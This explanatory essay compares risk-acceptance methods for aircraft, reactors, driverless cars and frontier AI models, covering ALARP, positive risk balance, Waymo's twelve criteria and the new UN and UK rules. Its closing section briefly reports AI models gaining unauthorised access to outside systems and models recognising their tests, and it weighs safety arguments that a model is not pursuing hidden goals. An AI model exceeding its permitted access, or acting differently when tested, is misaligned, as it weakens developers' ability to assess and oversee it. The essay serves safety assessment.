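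| Safety controls, lowest level (IEC 61508) | Dangerous failure in continuous use | 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 hours |
| Safety controls, highest level (IEC 61508) | Dangerous failure in continuous use | 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours |
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Nuclear power, France | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 per year | 300,000 reactor-years |

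Engineers calculate most failure rates for aircraft systems from the failure rates of their parts, since nobody collects 3 billion failure-free flight hours before approving an aircraft. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation understates the risk if one fault can disable both parts, such as a bug in software they share.

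Aviation's targets depend on how severe a failure's effects would be. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours, while one that could seriously injure a few passengers must happen less than once in 10 million. A regulator could likewise set a loose limit for vitamin C renewals and a strict one for blood thinners.

The numbers don't transfer easily between uses, however. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has separate targets for functions that operate once a year or less. The standard's second safety level allows such a function to fail once in 100 demands. An emergency shutdown needed once a year would fail about once a century, but a prescription service with the same reliability would get 10,000 of every million renewals wrong.

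A target for total risk also doesn't control who bears it. US rules for space launches therefore set two limits. Each launch may pose a risk of at most one in 10,000 to the public as a whole, and at most one in a million to the member of the public most at risk. The limit for an individual launch worker is ten times higher, which is easier to defend because workers chose the job and are paid for it.

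Car makers have mostly worked without an explicit figure for acceptable risk. Under their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The rating determines which safety measures they must take. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that the standard doesn't specify the level of risk it accepts or how much each measure reduces it. This worked well enough while a human driver could overrule the system, since the driver's ability served as the benchmark. A driverless car lacks that benchmark, so the manufacturer has to state what risk it accepts. European Union rules already require this, but leave the manufacturer to define the criteria.

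### Comparative and cost-based principles

HORIBA MIRA advises against one numerical threshold for every vehicle and lets manufacturers argue from other principles. One is GAMAB, French initials for "overall at least as good". A new system must be no riskier overall than the one it replaces, so someone has to measure the old system's risk. If 0.03% of renewals are bad when physicians review them all, the assistant would need about 10,000 trials without a bad renewal to show that it does no worse. Patients as a group then carry no more risk than before, though individual patients might. The principle also gives little reason to improve on a poor existing system.

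British safety regulation mainly uses a different principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company has to add each further safeguard unless its cost is out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs $1 per renewal and prevents one bad renewal in 10,000, and each bad renewal costs $40,000. The check saves an average of $4 per renewal, so the company should add it even if the assistant already meets its target. A $400 check with the same benefit would be hard to justify. Patients bear whatever risk is too expensive to remove, and how much risk that is depends on who estimates the costs.

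A clean record can't show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because a cheap safeguard may still be missing. Zamalloa-Chion notes that the US agency responsible for many large dams applies ALARP at every level of risk, even when the risk is already within its guidelines. Numerical limits and ALARP work well together, since the limit sets a minimum standard and ALARP gives companies a reason to exceed it.

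For driverless cars, the most popular principle is *positive risk balance*, which requires the cars to cause less harm than human drivers. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017, and the German car industry has relied on it since. It resembles GAMAB, with human driving as the existing system. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept it as a necessary condition but warn that the comparison is hard to make fairly. In Pennsylvania alone, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They also cite research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

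### Harm that a lower total can hide

Koopman and Widen's main objection extends Koopman's argument against judging safety by a single total. One problem is *risk transfer*, where the total falls but some group is worse off. They quote Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the benefit goes to occupants while more pedestrians die.

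Another is negligent driving. Suppose driverless cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A court would not accept 40 years of safe driving as an excuse for running a red light, and Koopman and Widen argue that a company shouldn't be excused because of its fleet's average. They also want safety figures to include crashes in which the other driver was to blame. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault.

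A subtler problem is *risk subsidy*, in which the safety benefit of one feature hides the risk added by another. Suppose the average car has 10 crashes per million miles, and a new model with automatic emergency braking has 7 when a person drives it and 9 when its self-driving software does. The company can truthfully say that its self-driving cars crash 10% less than average. But the fair comparison is with a human driving the same car, and by that measure the software increases crashes by 29%.

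Defenders of a net measure can answer that strict limits for each group can also lead to more deaths. In Goodall's example, banning the car leaves 900 more people dead, a serious harm that a regulator who imposes the ban should admit. But regulators usually have options other than accepting the car as it is or banning it. If the pedestrian deaths have a pattern, engineers can often fix the cause or keep the car off the roads where it occurs. A regulator can also approve a fleet because it reduces deaths while the courts still hold its maker liable for negligence in a particular crash.

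### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's reply is that safety assessors need both kinds of measure. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, call the choice between total harm and behaviour in individual events a false one. They list 12 criteria that Waymo uses before it releases new software, enters a new area or changes its vehicles. The criteria cover three layers of hazard: the vehicle with its sensors and computers, its driving behaviour, and the service around it, such as remote assistance and maintenance. Here they are grouped by how Waymo mainly judges them:

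| Main basis for judgement | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Performance measured against a target or benchmark | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeding traffic, compliance with road rules |
| Expert assessment, informed by measurements | Interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, high-severity scenarios, cybersecurity |
| Completion and quality of a process | System safety analysis, verification of requirements, worst-case review of bugs, risk management, monitoring in service |

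To test collision avoidance, Waymo runs its software through conflicts that other road users start and compares the results with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Each group of scenarios has its own pass mark. To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real crashes with simulated versions of near-collisions, estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity, and compares them with an adjusted human benchmark. This second measure is closer to a failure rate, and the decision takes statistical confidence into account here.

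The decision is a judgement. A specialist for each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, so nobody can change them to fit the results. But Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so the board weighs the criteria together.

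The board can also approve a release with limits, such as keeping the cars out of dense fog, introducing the software gradually, or capping the fleet's mileage in each city. Human drivers on Waymo's streets would have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so even if a new version were no safer than they are, a cap of 500,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes to about 0.1. Such limits make sense when the test record is short, as long as Waymo can detect problems before it raises the cap.

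These criteria address much of Koopman and Widen's complaint, since pedestrians and road rules get their own assessments. But Koopman and Widen want a car to meet every condition at once, while Waymo formally gives no criterion priority over the others. A good overall crash rate could therefore outweigh a poor result on road rules at Waymo, although Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked releases.

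Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the industry hasn't agreed on how to show readiness. But a company can publish the targets it already uses without waiting for its rivals. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes in 2026, published targets would have shown whether the cars had missed Waymo's standard or the standard was too loose. The journal version, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), keeps the same 12 criteria and suggests that companies could adapt them for less automated cars.

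### What regulators now require

Regulators have largely adopted the safety-case approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They must also have an audited safety management system and report how the cars perform in service.

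The UN rules set no single number that a car must reach, as the law firm Sidley explained when describing the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the rules as relying more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A proposed clarification, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the "competent and careful" standard a general concept, asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any method is better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard while tolerating quite different levels of risk.

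UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, while the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027. The dates may differ because there are two legal instruments with separate timetables.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than that of the average driver. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed on 9 September, proposes ten principles for deciding whether a vehicle meets it. Most describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and responding to hazards early. One is that cars should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which is close to what Koopman and Widen want.

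The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a car meets such a target, local crash data are patchy, and the crash record comes too late for the approval decision. These are good reasons for not setting a target for deaths, but they are less convincing for ordinary crashes. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 1.8 million miles in a year. At the American rate, human drivers would have about 3.5 reported crashes over that distance, so a year without one would rule out the human rate at 95% confidence. If the cars had 80% fewer crashes than human drivers, the fleet would have about an even chance of such a year.

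The government also has to report each year on how approved cars perform, and a numerical target would help with those reports even if it came too late for the first approval. Without one, the British approach relies on the assumption that cars which behave like careful drivers in tests will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. This assumption is plausible for everyday driving, but tests of behaviour may not reveal a rare software fault that no human driver has.

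The United States does not require government approval before a vehicle is released. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, many of which assume a human driver, and the national regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if a feature proves dangerous. Koopman and Widen (2024) described NHTSA as applying the test of unreasonable risk to particular behaviours, such as rolling through stop signs. Banning a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate would be a large change. Judging particular behaviours protects against dangerous patterns that an average hides, but only after the cars are on the road, so the public bears the risk until those patterns are found. NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rules, including how they might relate to future American regulation.

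### Acceptance levels for advanced AI models

Developers of advanced AI models face a harder version of this problem because the harms that worry them most have never happened. Anthropic defines its weapons thresholds by what a model can do and rates other risks in words such as "low". The evidence includes test scores and incident counts, but experts judge whether the risk is acceptable. Waymo's safety board also relies on judgement, but it can use the human crash rate as a benchmark, and Anthropic has no equivalent.

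There is a good case for relying on judgement here. Calculating a rate requires counting failures and opportunities for failure, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and the opportunities for one are hard to define. A model's abilities also change with each version, and a determined attacker will not behave like a random sample of users. Zamalloa-Chion thinks many people are far too relaxed about the risk of human extinction from AI, but values caution over precise estimates and doesn't want regulators to demand tiny probabilities that companies would then produce with clever experiments.

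A very low calculated risk can be misleading because the argument behind it may be wrong, just as a system with a clean record may still have a hidden fault. If there is a 1% chance that a risk calculated as one in a billion is really one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so reviewers should spend most of their time checking the argument.

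Confidence in a whole argument can be lower than confidence in each of its claims. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't seriously help someone build a weapon. The argument holds only if the tests covered the relevant skills, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and scores this low rule out serious help. If the developer has 95% confidence in each claim, confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%. A long argument therefore needs very high confidence in each claim, or the support of a second argument that doesn't depend on the first.

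The developer might add a second argument, that its safeguards would stop misuse even if the model were capable of it. If each argument has an 85% chance of being sound and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is about 98%. But both would fail if the testers had underestimated how skilfully an attacker can question the model. If that shared mistake accounts for a third of the doubt about each argument, the chance falls to about 94%. Anthropic's four kinds of support for its view that a model isn't pursuing hidden goals also need to be checked for shared mistakes, because experience with earlier models is less reassuring if those models also recognised their tests.

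The percentages in such a calculation are opinions, so the result is no more objective than a word such as "low", but it is easier to criticise. A reader who thinks a shared mistake is twice as likely can change that percentage and see how the result changes. The UK AI Security Institute's request that developers explain why their tests were sufficient helps in a similar way, by exposing the individual claims.

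People can also agree on a verdict in words while disagreeing about the risk. Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per release, and another takes it to mean one in 100,000. Over 100 releases, the first reader is accepting a risk of about 10% and the second a risk of 0.1%. A regulator can't compare "low" with the tolerated rate for a nuclear reactor, or use it with a loss ratio to decide whether to approve a release. When Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, readers couldn't tell how much the estimated risk had increased.

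Developers could make the judgement more precise by publishing a range for each word, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year", clearly labelled as an expert estimate. Nobody can check such a range against catastrophes, but the same experts could predict how often milder incidents will occur, such as a model getting into systems it has no permission to use. Outsiders could then compare those predictions with what happens after release. Waymo already uses its crash record to check its own forecasts. If the experts were often wrong about milder incidents, there would be little reason to trust their estimates for severe ones.
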